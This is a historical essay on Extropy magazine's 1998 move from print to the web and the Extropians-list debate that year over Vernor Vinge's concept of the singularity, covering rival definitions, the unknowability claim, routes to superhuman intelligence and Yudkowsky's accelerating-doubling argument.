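# Extropy's move from print to the web and its 1998 debate on the singularity

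## How Extropy left print and became a website

Extropy was a transhumanist magazine that published 17 print issues between 1988 and 1996. Max More, an English philosopher who had settled in California, edited it. On 14 February 1998 the magazine reopened as a website, Extropy Online. Its publisher, the non-profit Extropy Institute, also held conferences, sent its members a newsletter and ran an email discussion list. Part of a debate on the singularity took place on that list in September 1998. The writer Vernor Vinge used the term "singularity" for the change that would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence.

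### The magazine and its circle

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. In *The Extropian Principles* (1998), More presented it as a relative of humanism, with the same attachment to reason, progress and human well-being, and described extropianism as one "brand" of transhumanism. In *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that transhumanism is new because it drops the assumption that human nature is fixed. Traditional futurology and nearly all political thinking make that assumption, though they allow for better tools, greater wealth and a changed culture.

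Extropians placed their hopes in technologies such as uploading, which would copy the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Outsiders tended to consider this eccentric. In June 1997 a subscriber to the email list posted *Re: Extropian cult listing*, which quoted an entry from the web version of the book alt.culture. The entry described a "mini-cult of fewer than 500 members" and listed uploading with cryogenics and time travel.

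More had studied at Oxford and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity, according to a cover story in The Observer (1995). There he met Tom Bell, who wrote under the name T.0. Morrow. Bell supplied the title *Extropy*, and in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (T0Morrow, 1997) he recalled coining the word in January 1988 while reading about entropy interpreted in terms of information. He wanted a word for movement towards greater information, and "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning. By 1997 More's definition was much looser, more a list of things to value than a measurable quantity. It covered how intelligent, orderly, lively and varied a system is, how much information and opportunity it contains, and how far it can still grow.

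The two men photocopied 50 copies of the first issue and gave them to anyone who would take one, More (2001) recalled in *Re: Re-crafting the extropian image*. The magazine's subtitle was at first "Vaccine For Future Shock" and later "Journal of Transhumanist Thought", according to *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (Deku-shrub, 2017), an account of an effort to reassemble the back issues.

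The Extropy Institute grew out of the magazine, but its own documents give different founding dates. *Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information* (More, 1997) gives 1992 as the year the institute, by then a tax-exempt educational corporation, was founded. *Next Steps*, the letter in which its last president, Natasha Vita-More, announced its closure in 2006, states that More and Bell formed it in 1990. Both dates may be right if the two men used the name before they incorporated.

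The email list, known as the Extropians list, began in 1991 and was private for its first five years. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) told a subscriber in August 1996 that no archive of that period exists. A public archive had opened a couple of weeks earlier. Because it starts just before the last print issue, the end of print and the move to the web can be dated almost to the day from More's announcements, while much of what is known about the earlier years rests on recollection.

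### Issue 17

On 2 August 1996 More, in *EXTROPY #17 details* (1996), posted the contents of an issue due later that month. Its eight features were a fair sample of extropian interests:

- Amara Graps interviewed Fiorella Terenzi under the title "Jamming with the Cosmos".
- Michael Perry reported from an anti-ageing conference in Las Vegas, and Ralph Merkle from one on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules.
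- Peter Voss wrote an introduction to overcoming limits in the present.
- Reilly Jones criticised John Perry Barlow's declaration of the independence of cyberspace.
- Ari Requicha wrote on molecular robots and the prospect of programming matter like software.
- The legal theorist Michael Shapiro gave an interview on performance enhancement.
- More asked why Timothy Leary, the campaigner for psychedelic drugs, had chosen cremation over freezing.

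The rest of the issue included a humorous tax form by Bart Kosko, a column on the supplements DHEA and creatine, a page of fractal mazes, and book reviews.

Very little of this concerns AI, and none of the features is about machine intelligence, uploading or the singularity. The closest items are a review of Paul Churchland's book on the brain, *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul*, a review by Anders Sandberg of Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, and short news items on computers and computer-nerve interfaces. One issue is a small sample, and Deku-shrub lists AI among the themes of earlier issues. Still, a reader who knew only the last printed issue would not have guessed that Extropy's circle would spend part of 1998 arguing about superhuman minds.

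More's August notice doesn't suggest that print was about to end. He was still selling four-issue subscriptions for $17. Issue 17, dated "2nd half 1996", was the second issue of its volume, which suggests two issues a year, so a new subscriber would have expected copies into 1998. The decision to stop printing was therefore probably made between August 1996 and March 1997.

The institute was already using the web to supplement the print magazine. On 12 September 1996, More announced in *Extropy #17 on ExI web site* (1996) that the institute's site now had the contents list, some samples, and a few full pieces, including Sandberg's review and Jones's critique of Barlow.

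### From July 1997 to February 1998

The first notice of the move came on 21 March 1997, when More told the list in *Extropy Institute information* (1997) that Extropy would go to the web with issue 18, due in July. He still thought of the web version as a numbered issue with a release date, like its predecessors. The institute's official web page was under construction, and he directed readers to a better developed extropian site elsewhere.

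No issue appeared in July. In August the institute held its third conference, EXTRO-3, in San Jose, with the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as keynote speaker and 165 people attending. On 13 November More gave a new date, late November, and no longer mentioned issue 18. On 1 December, in a message to the thread *Re: When was the last time an extropian post changed your life?* (1997), he told a correspondent to look for his essay on self-ownership in Extropy Online "in about two weeks", but that date slipped too.

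The site opened on 14 February 1998, seven months after the first date More had promised and about a year and a half after the last printed issue. In *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading*, More (1998) joked that the magazine had "passed beyond its physical form, now having uploaded". He thanked an editorial team, the webmaster and layout editor Derek Strong, and Vita-More, who had worked on the pages and their graphics. The site would publish new articles and reviews as they were ready rather than in issues, and would add an archive of material from the printed issues.

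More listed fifteen subject areas for the site. "Artificial intelligence, neural-computer interfacing, and uploading" came first, and the ethics of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI came third. When he described the magazine eleven months earlier, he had put life extension first and "machine intelligence and artificial life" near the end of a list of additional topics, after electronic money and competing currencies. Such a list is partly advertising, and its order may be partly due to chance, but the site later published essays on AI and uploading, so the change went beyond wording.

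### What membership bought

Until 1997, Americans who joined the institute received the magazine with their membership. After the print edition ended, More had to offer something else, and he changed the membership terms twice within a year.

| Date | Annual dues in the US | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | $40 | Extropy; the newsletter Exponent every two months; discounts |
| March 1997 | $30 | Exponent; discounts on conferences, back issues, books and tapes |
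| November 1997 | $95, students $30 | Exponent every quarter; discounts; subscription to the email list; for full members also social events, two back issues, a conference tape, a T-shirt, mug or mousepad on renewal, and the right to sponsor another member |

The first change lowered the dues by $10, close to the $8.50 that two issues a year cost at the subscription price. The second more than tripled the price for non-students, while the newsletter went from six issues a year to four.

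On 30 November, More also announced that only members would be able to post to the Extropians list, though anyone could still read it. Sullivan (1997) replied in *META: ExI dues; list quality* that he could not justify paying the new $95 dues and was unimpressed by the T-shirt and the mug. He also recalled that a list fee of only $8 had "hit the list hard some years ago".

More defended the plan on economic grounds. In another message of 1 December, he argued that making posting a benefit of membership would give more people a reason to join and allow the institute to do more. The change might also help the institute survive, since it could not do so "for much longer at the old, low membership rates". In *Member benefits, list changes, ExI* (1997), More added that the $30 rate had been a low point and that the institute would not exist without its members. He pointed out that members had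 paid $25 less than others to attend EXTRO-3, so the rest of a year's membership had cost those who went $5.

The same night, More asked in *New option* (1997) for views on the alternative of leaving the Extropians list as it was and adding a second one for members. He was still planning two lists in May 1998, when he announced in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (1998) that an open list would accept all participants, including "anti-Extropian" ones, and all topics, while a members' list would leave aside debate over basic values and discuss ideas in depth. If he had kept to the November plan, a narrower range of people would have taken part in the singularity debate that September.

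### Why print ended

More gave his fullest account of the magazine's difficulties in June 2001, more than four years after he announced the move. Subscribers to the list were asking why the technology magazine Wired had thrived while Extropy and another magazine, Mondo 2000, had not. One of them, James Rogers, thought that Extropy had content but was neither "sexy" nor very accessible. More disagreed about accessibility, comparing the magazine with Scientific American, and said its look had been improving. He thought the crucial difference was money. Wired had started with massive advertising, some of it on the sides of Los Angeles buses, while Extropy and the institute had started with almost nothing and never had funds for marketing.

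Extropy was short of money and could not pay its writers. More handled marketing and production himself and chased payments from distributors, whom he called "a major pain", while the institute employed him full-time at what he called a pitiful salary. He disliked these tasks and did not think he had been good at the business side. In *Extropy magazine*, a message sent the previous day, More (2001) put the final print run at around 4,000 copies and described a print magazine as "a tremendous amount of work". At the American subscription price, 4,000 copies would have brought in about $17,000 an issue if subscribers had bought every one, before printing, postage and any distributor's share.

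This explanation is plausible but not certain. More was answering questions about why the magazine had stayed small and what a revival would require, and he listed the burdens of print without saying which made him stop. He was also looking back after several years in which, by his own account, he had become much more business-minded.

More gave no direct reason for the move in his notices from the time. In March and November 1997 he announced the new medium and the expected date, and presented the move as simply the next step. He came closest to a reason in a message of 2 March 1997, *Extropy Institute: New Directions; free newsletter*, which announced a "refined focus" on building a network of thinkers, researchers, entrepreneurs and communicators. A printed magazine would matter less to an institute with that aim, particularly one with a busy email list, but More did not mention print.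 His remark of December 1997 about the institute's survival is better evidence, because it shows that money was short at the time and not only in retrospect, although he offered it as a reason for higher dues.

Extropy therefore most likely left print because of a lack of money and More's workload, though the change of focus may have made the decision easier. Publishing on the web removed the need for a printer and distributors, but the institute still needed volunteers to write, edit and commission articles.

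### Extropy Online after the launch

More gave up the daily editing within three months. On 30 April 1998 he handed the post of main editor to Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko in *New Main Editor for Extropy Online* (1998). He called Chislenko his first choice, citing Chislenko's intellectual accomplishments and long familiarity with the magazine's subjects. Chislenko would now receive ideas for articles and reviews, while More stayed on as editor-in-chief and oversaw the general direction.

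By June 2001 the site had stalled. A subscriber named Frank remarked that no new article seemed to have appeared for more than a year, which would put the last one in the spring of 2000 or earlier. Chislenko, the editor, had died on 8 May 2000; Jacob (2000), in *Re: Our friend Sasha Chislenko is dead*, quoted More's notice to the list. Nobody in these exchanges attributed the lack of new articles to his death, and there were other strains. More had put work into a separate web publication, which he introduced in *Announcing the TRANSHUMANIST TIMES*, with Vita-More as design director and associate editor. He also no longer worked for the institute as an employee. In October 2000 More wrote in *ExI memberships* (2000) of "extremely limited funds", conceded that members might feel the institute had been unresponsive, and offered a free year to those who thought they had received too little for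 their dues.

More wrote in 2001 that paid membership had peaked while the magazine was being published and had not returned to that level despite an "enormous expansion in awareness of the ideas". He gave no figures. Losing the magazine may have reduced membership, since the printed copy was the most tangible thing members had received. The rise in dues from $30 to $95 may have too, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. People also had less need to join. According to More, Extropy had been the main way for people of this outlook to find one another before the web became pervasive. By 2001 they could do so without paying, and the institute itself had a large number of what it called "Free Electronic Members".

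More did not rule out a revival, but he would not do the old work again, and he wanted staff and decent funding first. A senior writer at Wired had told him a few days earlier that he would gladly work on a new Extropy for the satisfaction alone. Extropy instead relaunched on the institute's website in February 2002 as *Extropy: The Journal of Transhumanist Solutions*, with Ziana Astralos as editor and More still editor-in-chief. The announcement survives in *Re: EXTROPY: The Journal of Transhumanist Solutions* (Metzger, 2002), a complaint that quotes all of it to show other subscribers how badly its formatting came out in a plain-text mail reader.

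The relaunched journal was to have a "problem-solving focus", and its list of eighteen subjects leaned towards planning, longevity, decision-making and the innovation economy. Artificial intelligence had been first on the 1998 list but was now last, and uploading was no longer included.

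## What "singularity" meant, and whether the future beyond it could be known

The 1998 debate drew on a paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, gave in March 1993 at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), better known as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people very closely linked to machines, or in people enhanced through biology. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

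Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals usually adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials faster still would bring a world as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. They would also create yet more intelligent minds, at shorter and shorter intervals.

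Vinge credited the mathematician John von Neumann with using the word "singularity" earlier, but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress speeding up. The statistician I. J. Good had come closer to Vinge's meaning in the 1960s with his "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task designs a better machine. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb.

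He also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A human-equivalent mind running very fast would have only "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. He illustrated this with a dog's mind running at great speed, which might live a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

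### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* he listed the 34 people, including himself, whom he had invited to comment on it. Thirteen sent comments. On 17 August, he told the Extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) that comments had been limited to 1,500 words each, that Vinge would reply by 1 September, and that anyone could then join two weeks of open debate on the list. The debate ran from 6 to 20 September.

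The commentators included three science-fiction writers, Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, and a specialist in quantum computing, Michael Nielsen. The other commentators were More, Bostrom, Hanson, Anders Sandberg, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Damien Sullivan, Alexander Chislenko, who was by then the main editor of Extropy Online, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called himself a cognitive engineer. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Gunther Stent were invited but sent no comments. Minsky and Moravec were the best-known AI researchers invited, and Vinge had contrasted Stent's forecast of an end to progress with his own.

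Hanson had planned to put excerpts from the open debate in Extropy Online, but in 1998 the site published more than that: the thirteen comments, Vinge's detailed replies and a selection of messages from the list. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted the discussion but credited only eight commentators, leaving out Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Its readers therefore miss the singularity's most committed advocate and one of the main arguments against unknowability. The book also dates the first publication to 2000, about two years too late.

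### Rival definitions

Bostrom began by complaining that different authors used the word for different things, and that the same author sometimes did so on different occasions. He separated three claims:

- **Verticality:** at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

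Vinge seemed to believe that machines would surpass people, that progress would shoot upwards, and that people could not predict the result. Bostrom could not tell whether all three claims were part of the definition of "singularity". If the first two came true but people turned out to have forecast the result fairly well, either no singularity would have occurred, or one would have occurred and Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but wanted an answer so that the participants would not talk past one another.

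Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", reported that Sandberg divided the term's meanings differently, into three. In the "Transcension", people become more than human and turn into something unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is the point on an S-shaped curve where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of runaway progress. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is the date after which much of what happens is too strange to predict or understand. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous version because it overwhelms people. He complained that many discussions stop once someone says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end a discussion by appealing to the will of God.

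Broderick took Vinge to mean only a barrier to confident forecasting. Vinge replied that the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had in mind the use of "singularity" in general relativity for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. McCluskey disliked the word because its mathematical overtones encouraged apocalyptic expectations, and he suggested "transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the name implied something going to infinity, which he had never meant, but noted that "transcendence" had religious associations.

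Chislenko had once believed in a single turning point. In the early 1970s his father, a theoretical biologist, drew him a graph of how quickly complex systems had developed, from galaxies to recent technology, and its line reached the axis at 2030. By 1998 Chislenko no longer expected a single event. He preferred the term ["Concept Horizon"], because a horizon implies an observer. Different people reach their horizons at different times, and each horizon keeps shifting. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they had no useful model of the forces changing their civilisation.

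Vinge's own definition, which he repeated several times during the exchange, was that the creation of superhuman intelligence looks like "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that such intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In Bostrom's terms, Vinge kept Superintelligence, made Unpredictability a matter of degree and dropped Verticality, which he now described as a plausible side effect.

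This version agrees with the 1993 paper in one respect, since Vinge had already called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. It is also much harder to dispute than the paper, in which Vinge gave dates and suggested that the old rules might vanish "in the blink of an eye". Few of the 1998 commentators would have denied that superhuman minds would make progress harder to follow.

### The unknowability claim

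Vinge had written in 1993 that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations had once reached the unknowable only millions of years ahead, he said, but now reached it soon. In a 1995 Wired interview with Kevin Kelly, which Nielsen quoted at the head of his comment, Vinge said more bluntly that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the creation of machines smarter than any human. Hanson also drew on Vinge's remarks for the goldfish analogy, in which people would be as clueless about posthumans as goldfish are about people.

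Vinge did not present this as a formal argument, but his remarks supply the steps:

1. The minds that matter after the singularity will be strongly superhuman, different from ours in kind as well as speed.
2. They will be as far above us as we are above goldfish.
3. A creature cannot understand a mind so far above its own.
4. These minds will determine what happens, so anyone who cannot understand them cannot foresee the future.

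Hanson attacked the goldfish analogy for assuming that intelligence is a single scale on which each creature is baffled by anything well above it. He thought the sciences of mind had shown that intelligence has many dimensions. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, so how well they understand another mind should depend mainly on how much they know about minds in general.

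As evidence, Hanson pointed to simple computer programs that could "understand" almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail, and to CYC, a smarter system that needed less explanation. This evidence is weak, because a program can store a statement and draw inferences from it without understanding it in Vinge's sense. Hanson's example of quantum computers is better, because people had learned a great deal about these unfamiliar machines after only a few years of serious study. He therefore expected the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon.

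Sullivan's argument also assumes that no second threshold lies above the human one. He tried to justify this assumption using the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Sullivan argued that many people can act as such machines, so a superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch. He saw no reason to believe in such a gap, though he conceded that if he was wrong he might never know it.

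The argument depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time and memory". Someone who worked through a superhuman calculation by hand might reach the right answer without seeing why it was right, and would reach it far too late for it to matter. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. In July 1998, a subscriber made a similar concession on the list about the greater minds of science fiction. People might eventually understand them in detail, but that understanding could be obsolete by then. The subscriber compared this to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. Hanson's answer to the problem of memory, though not to that of time, was that groups of people already understand things, and manage systems, that are too complex for any one person.

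Nielsen questioned the fourth step, that superhuman minds would determine everything. He argued that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Machines might also want a niche that humans do not occupy. Humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, yet in many respects they don't get in each other's way. If machines dominated only some areas, human life in the others would remain about as predictable as before. Vinge found such coexistence plausible, though he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay in the human domain.

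It is also doubtful that prediction requires understanding. The programmer Hal Finney, who had been on Hanson's list of invitees, used a version of the analogy in which people are insects. He suggested that insects probably understand nothing, but have a working model of the world built into their behaviour. A butterfly's model of a human contains little more than "large animal, avoid", but that is often correct. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived around people without any idea of what people think. Humans might likewise predict the parts of posthuman behaviour that fit human concepts, while missing the rest.

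Finney's case shows that prediction does not require equal intelligence. It is less reassuring about the future, because natural selection shaped insects' instincts over a very long time, and people would meet superhuman minds without any such history.

Bostrom also distinguished predicting how posthumans behave from knowing what their lives feel like. If they filled the universe with pleasure, humans might foresee this and still have no idea how it would feel. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, some of their behaviour should be predictable from economic reasoning. He also thought that the creators' values might make the future predictable in much greater detail.

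Nielsen looked for limits that would apply to any mind. He argued that an event is predictable if observers can rate some outcomes as more probable than others, as they could before the American presidential election of 1996. Physics already rules some outcomes out. Signals very probably cannot travel faster than light, and a 1982 theorem shows that no device can copy unknown quantum states. Computer scientists had also proved that no classical or quantum computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, since even modest cases would require impossible amounts of time and space.

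The 1982 theorem also supports Nielsen's point that people can discover new limits on future technology without any new physics, since its proof used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Yet these examples do not count against Unpredictability as Bostrom defined it, because his definition exempts whatever follows directly from physics. Nielsen conceded that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Bostrom's example of competing agents goes further towards answering Vinge, because it concerns what superhuman minds would do and not only what they could not do.

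Bostrom's other, practical objection was that if nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell which present actions would make it better or worse, and there is no reason to try to steer. This shows that Vinge could not consistently hold the strong claim in full, though it does not prove the claim false, since a situation may really be hopeless. In 1993 Vinge had written that people were free to set the initial conditions and could make events unfold in less harmful ways, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. Such advice requires at least some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes.

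Eugene Leitl, another invitee, warned of the opposite danger in July 1998. He thought that assuming useful forecasts could span decades of dramatic growth would give people a false sense that they could plan sensibly. His warning is a good reason to treat such forecasts as tentative, but not to abandon them, since people who make no forecasts still take actions that have consequences.

### Vinge's retreat

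Vinge was surprised that the most frequent objection was to the strong claim that the future beyond the singularity was unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. He was confident only of the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind and less knowable than in the past.

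He also sketched a superhuman mind that people could imagine fairly well. Only a small part of a human mind is self-aware. In a superhuman mind, the self-aware part might be no deeper than a human's, while the rest coordinated vast amounts of information. From outside, it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the world beyond the singularity. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, though he did not quite rebuke them. He added that if the transition were gradual, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

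In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), posted on 7 September, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not literal. He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and moved the dispute to how soon and how fast the change would come.

The milder wording also had a problem, which Sullivan raised on 13 September. If the singularity means only that progress exceeds what any individual can understand, it may already have happened. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions rest on more information-processing than one person could do alone. Another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, argued three days later that the singularity is always in the future, because people can see further ahead as they advance.

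Vinge agreed in his reply of 19 September that someone who became superhuman would see a horizon and not a singularity, but he still preferred "singularity". He argued that human minds had been flexible enough to cope with past horizons, but that this change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He also objected that "horizon" suggests the same person travels towards it and arrives. An embryo becomes a child, but it seems odd to describe the child as an embryo that has moved along. If minds could merge and divide like processes in a computer network, it might be unclear who had reached the other side.

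The goldfish comparison reappeared less than two weeks after Hanson had accepted the milder claim. Vinge no longer thought he could defend total unknowability, but he still found it persuasive. His point about identity is the stronger part of his remaining case because it does not depend on ranking minds by intelligence. People might be able to predict a great deal about a world beyond the singularity and still be unable to say what would count as their own survival in it.

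### How the debate ended

Hanson had tried to keep the discussion on Vinge's concept of the singularity, and by 11 September he was frustrated. He complained that many people foresaw a great and rapid change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. In the thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test. He said people needed a specific model to debate, with assumptions that others could challenge, and he offered his own. Hanson answered that he had asked about Vinge's concept precisely to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". If Vinge would not defend his claims, Hanson would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis.

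Yudkowsky objected to the premise. He argued that the singularity was an event that happens to a civilisation, which Vinge had noticed rather than invented, and that people's ideas about it mattered only so far as they described it correctly. He added that people could discuss facts about Earth but not facts about Vinge's mind, unless Vinge wanted to spend a lot of time on them.

Yudkowsky was right about what ultimately matters, since whether superhuman machines appear doesn't depend on what Vinge meant. But Hanson's method of holding Vinge to his published words was useful. The commentators used it to get a real concession on unknowability from Vinge before the open debate began. It worked less well on the question of speed, where Vinge offered mainly analogies.

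On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge restated his two points and added that they did not specify the form of the posthuman world. About half an hour later Hanson conceded, writing "O.K. Uncle." He said he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a discussion. By "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Vinge's dramatic opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

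Yudkowsky continued the argument in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a long web page that began as a response to the discussion and expanded on his 1,500-word comment. On the list, he summed up the two weeks in mock-biblical verse, in which the singularity appears to each participant in terms of his own profession and "the whole truth was known to none". On 20 September, Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin and could now confirm that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to human beings.

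## Which routes lead to superhuman intelligence, and how fast

Vinge's 1993 paper named four routes to superhuman intelligence but did not include uploading. A year later, More printed an essay on uploading in Extropy. By 1998 the commentators were arguing over which technology would come first, whether it would lead to the others, and how long the step from a machine of human ability to one far beyond it would take.

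### Hanson's uploads

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that artificial intelligence might be one of the hardest design tasks people face. Computers might then match the brain's processing power well before anyone could write software to match its abilities. Hanson thought people could get around this by copying a brain they did not understand. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each small unit, such as a synapse or a cell, changes state as it interacts with others. They would then take a brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. He compared this to porting software, because a programmer who knows a program's language can move it to a new machine without knowing how it works.

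An upload could also run fast. Hanson assumed that a brain model needs a million billion instructions per second to run at human speed, and that engineers could build computers from molecular-scale mechanical parts. Under those assumptions, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain that ran about 260 times faster than a person's and used about 16 watts. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* describes a sequel about these tiny people, "Lilliputian Uploads", which Extropy printed in 1995. By Vinge's standard they would be only weakly superhuman, since they would be human minds running faster.

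Hanson expected copying to matter more than speed. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to be copied. The copy would need no upbringing or training and could start work at once. The lawyer might well agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even after repaying a loan for its new brain and body. Even if only a few lawyers agreed, they would keep making copies until the wage for contract law fell close to the lowest that any of them would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person. Since total wealth would still rise, Hanson advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than try to delay or segregate them.

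Hanson called this a sharp transition. Four years later he was a leading sceptic about sudden change, but the transition he described here came from cheap copying and didn't require anyone to design a better mind. He also expected some things to slow it down. Early uploads would work alongside ordinary people, on processes tuned to human speed, so buying much faster hardware might not be worth the cost. Also in 1994, Extropy printed part of an email debate in which Hanson doubted that nanotechnology would bring as sudden a transition as Eric Drexler feared.

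### How one technology could lead to another

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom left open which technology would come first, but he considered superintelligence and nanotechnology the most important and thought that either would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. People could then build a mind from scratch to run on them, using neural networks, genetic algorithms (programs that improve through mutation and selection) or, less probably, classical AI. Alternatively, they could upload outstanding people and run them at high speed.

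Bostrom's intuition was that, with adequate hardware, building a mind from scratch would succeed fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. If the software proved very hard, the first weak superintelligences might be uploads. If uploading was not possible either, the singularity would be delayed.

He expected less from nanotechnology alone. Progress would be very fast by 1998 standards, but the work of designing complex machines would still slow it, and it would take several years for nanotechnology to produce most goods. Vinge agreed that this would not amount to a singularity. Bostrom thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce one, though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

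Yudkowsky thought uploading was the harder route. In June 1999 he told the list that 2040 sounded about right as an estimate for uploading one person, given an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. After that, he said, the singularity would come "on a silver platter", because anyone could speed up the uploaded mind.

Bostrom's argument relies heavily on hardware, and Chislenko thought hardware alone would not get far. If engineers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and forty years later had a million times more memory and speed, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Vinge had made a similar point with his example of a dog's mind running at high speed. Better minds would need better design methods, which would have to be invented by slow humans or found by automated evolution. Evolution works poorly where each trial takes a long time, as with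 spaceship controls, or where failure would be disastrous, as in a nuclear power plant.

Chislenko also distrusted growth curves. He had seen people get excited about population, then energy, space travel and computing power, each time just before growth slowed. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge replied that hardware deserved special attention because powerful computation plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. They disagreed mainly over whether extra computing power only runs old designs faster or also helps people find better ones.

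Chislenko (1997) described a slower route, in which intelligence would rise without anyone building a separate superhuman mind. His Extropy Online essay, *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*, is dated 1997, although the site did not open until February 1998. He argued that people have always extended themselves mainly with tools outside the body. Implants are difficult because the body has no clean internal connections for new parts, while external tools can improve independently of their users. He called a person with such external extensions a "fyborg", short for functional cyborg, and considered lecture notes and much software to be parts of a person's memory and thinking already. As tools moved and sorted more of the information, people might become "semantic sensors" that judge what things mean and are worth, while machines organise the flow of knowledge.

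### Yudkowsky's speed-up calculation

On 18 September 1998 Hanson quoted an argument from *Staring Into the Singularity*, a web page by Yudkowsky, and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years, with human researchers doing the work. Yudkowsky supposed that computers would match human intelligence in about 2035 and then take over the research. Their first doubling would take two years. They would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling, again two years' work, would take them one year, and the one after that six months.

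| Doubling | Calendar time needed | Total time elapsed | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 times |
| 10th | about 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 1,024 times |

The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so all the doublings fit into four years. On paper, the speed becomes infinite at the end of that time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense rather than Vinge's.

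The result depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each doubling instead takes *r* times as much work as the one before, it takes *r*/2 times as long, and the total is 2 ÷ (1 − *r*/2) years, provided *r* is less than 2. If *r* is 1.5, the explosion takes eight years instead of four. If *r* is 2, the extra work exactly offsets the researchers' greater speed, and speeds keep doubling every two years. If *r* is more than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

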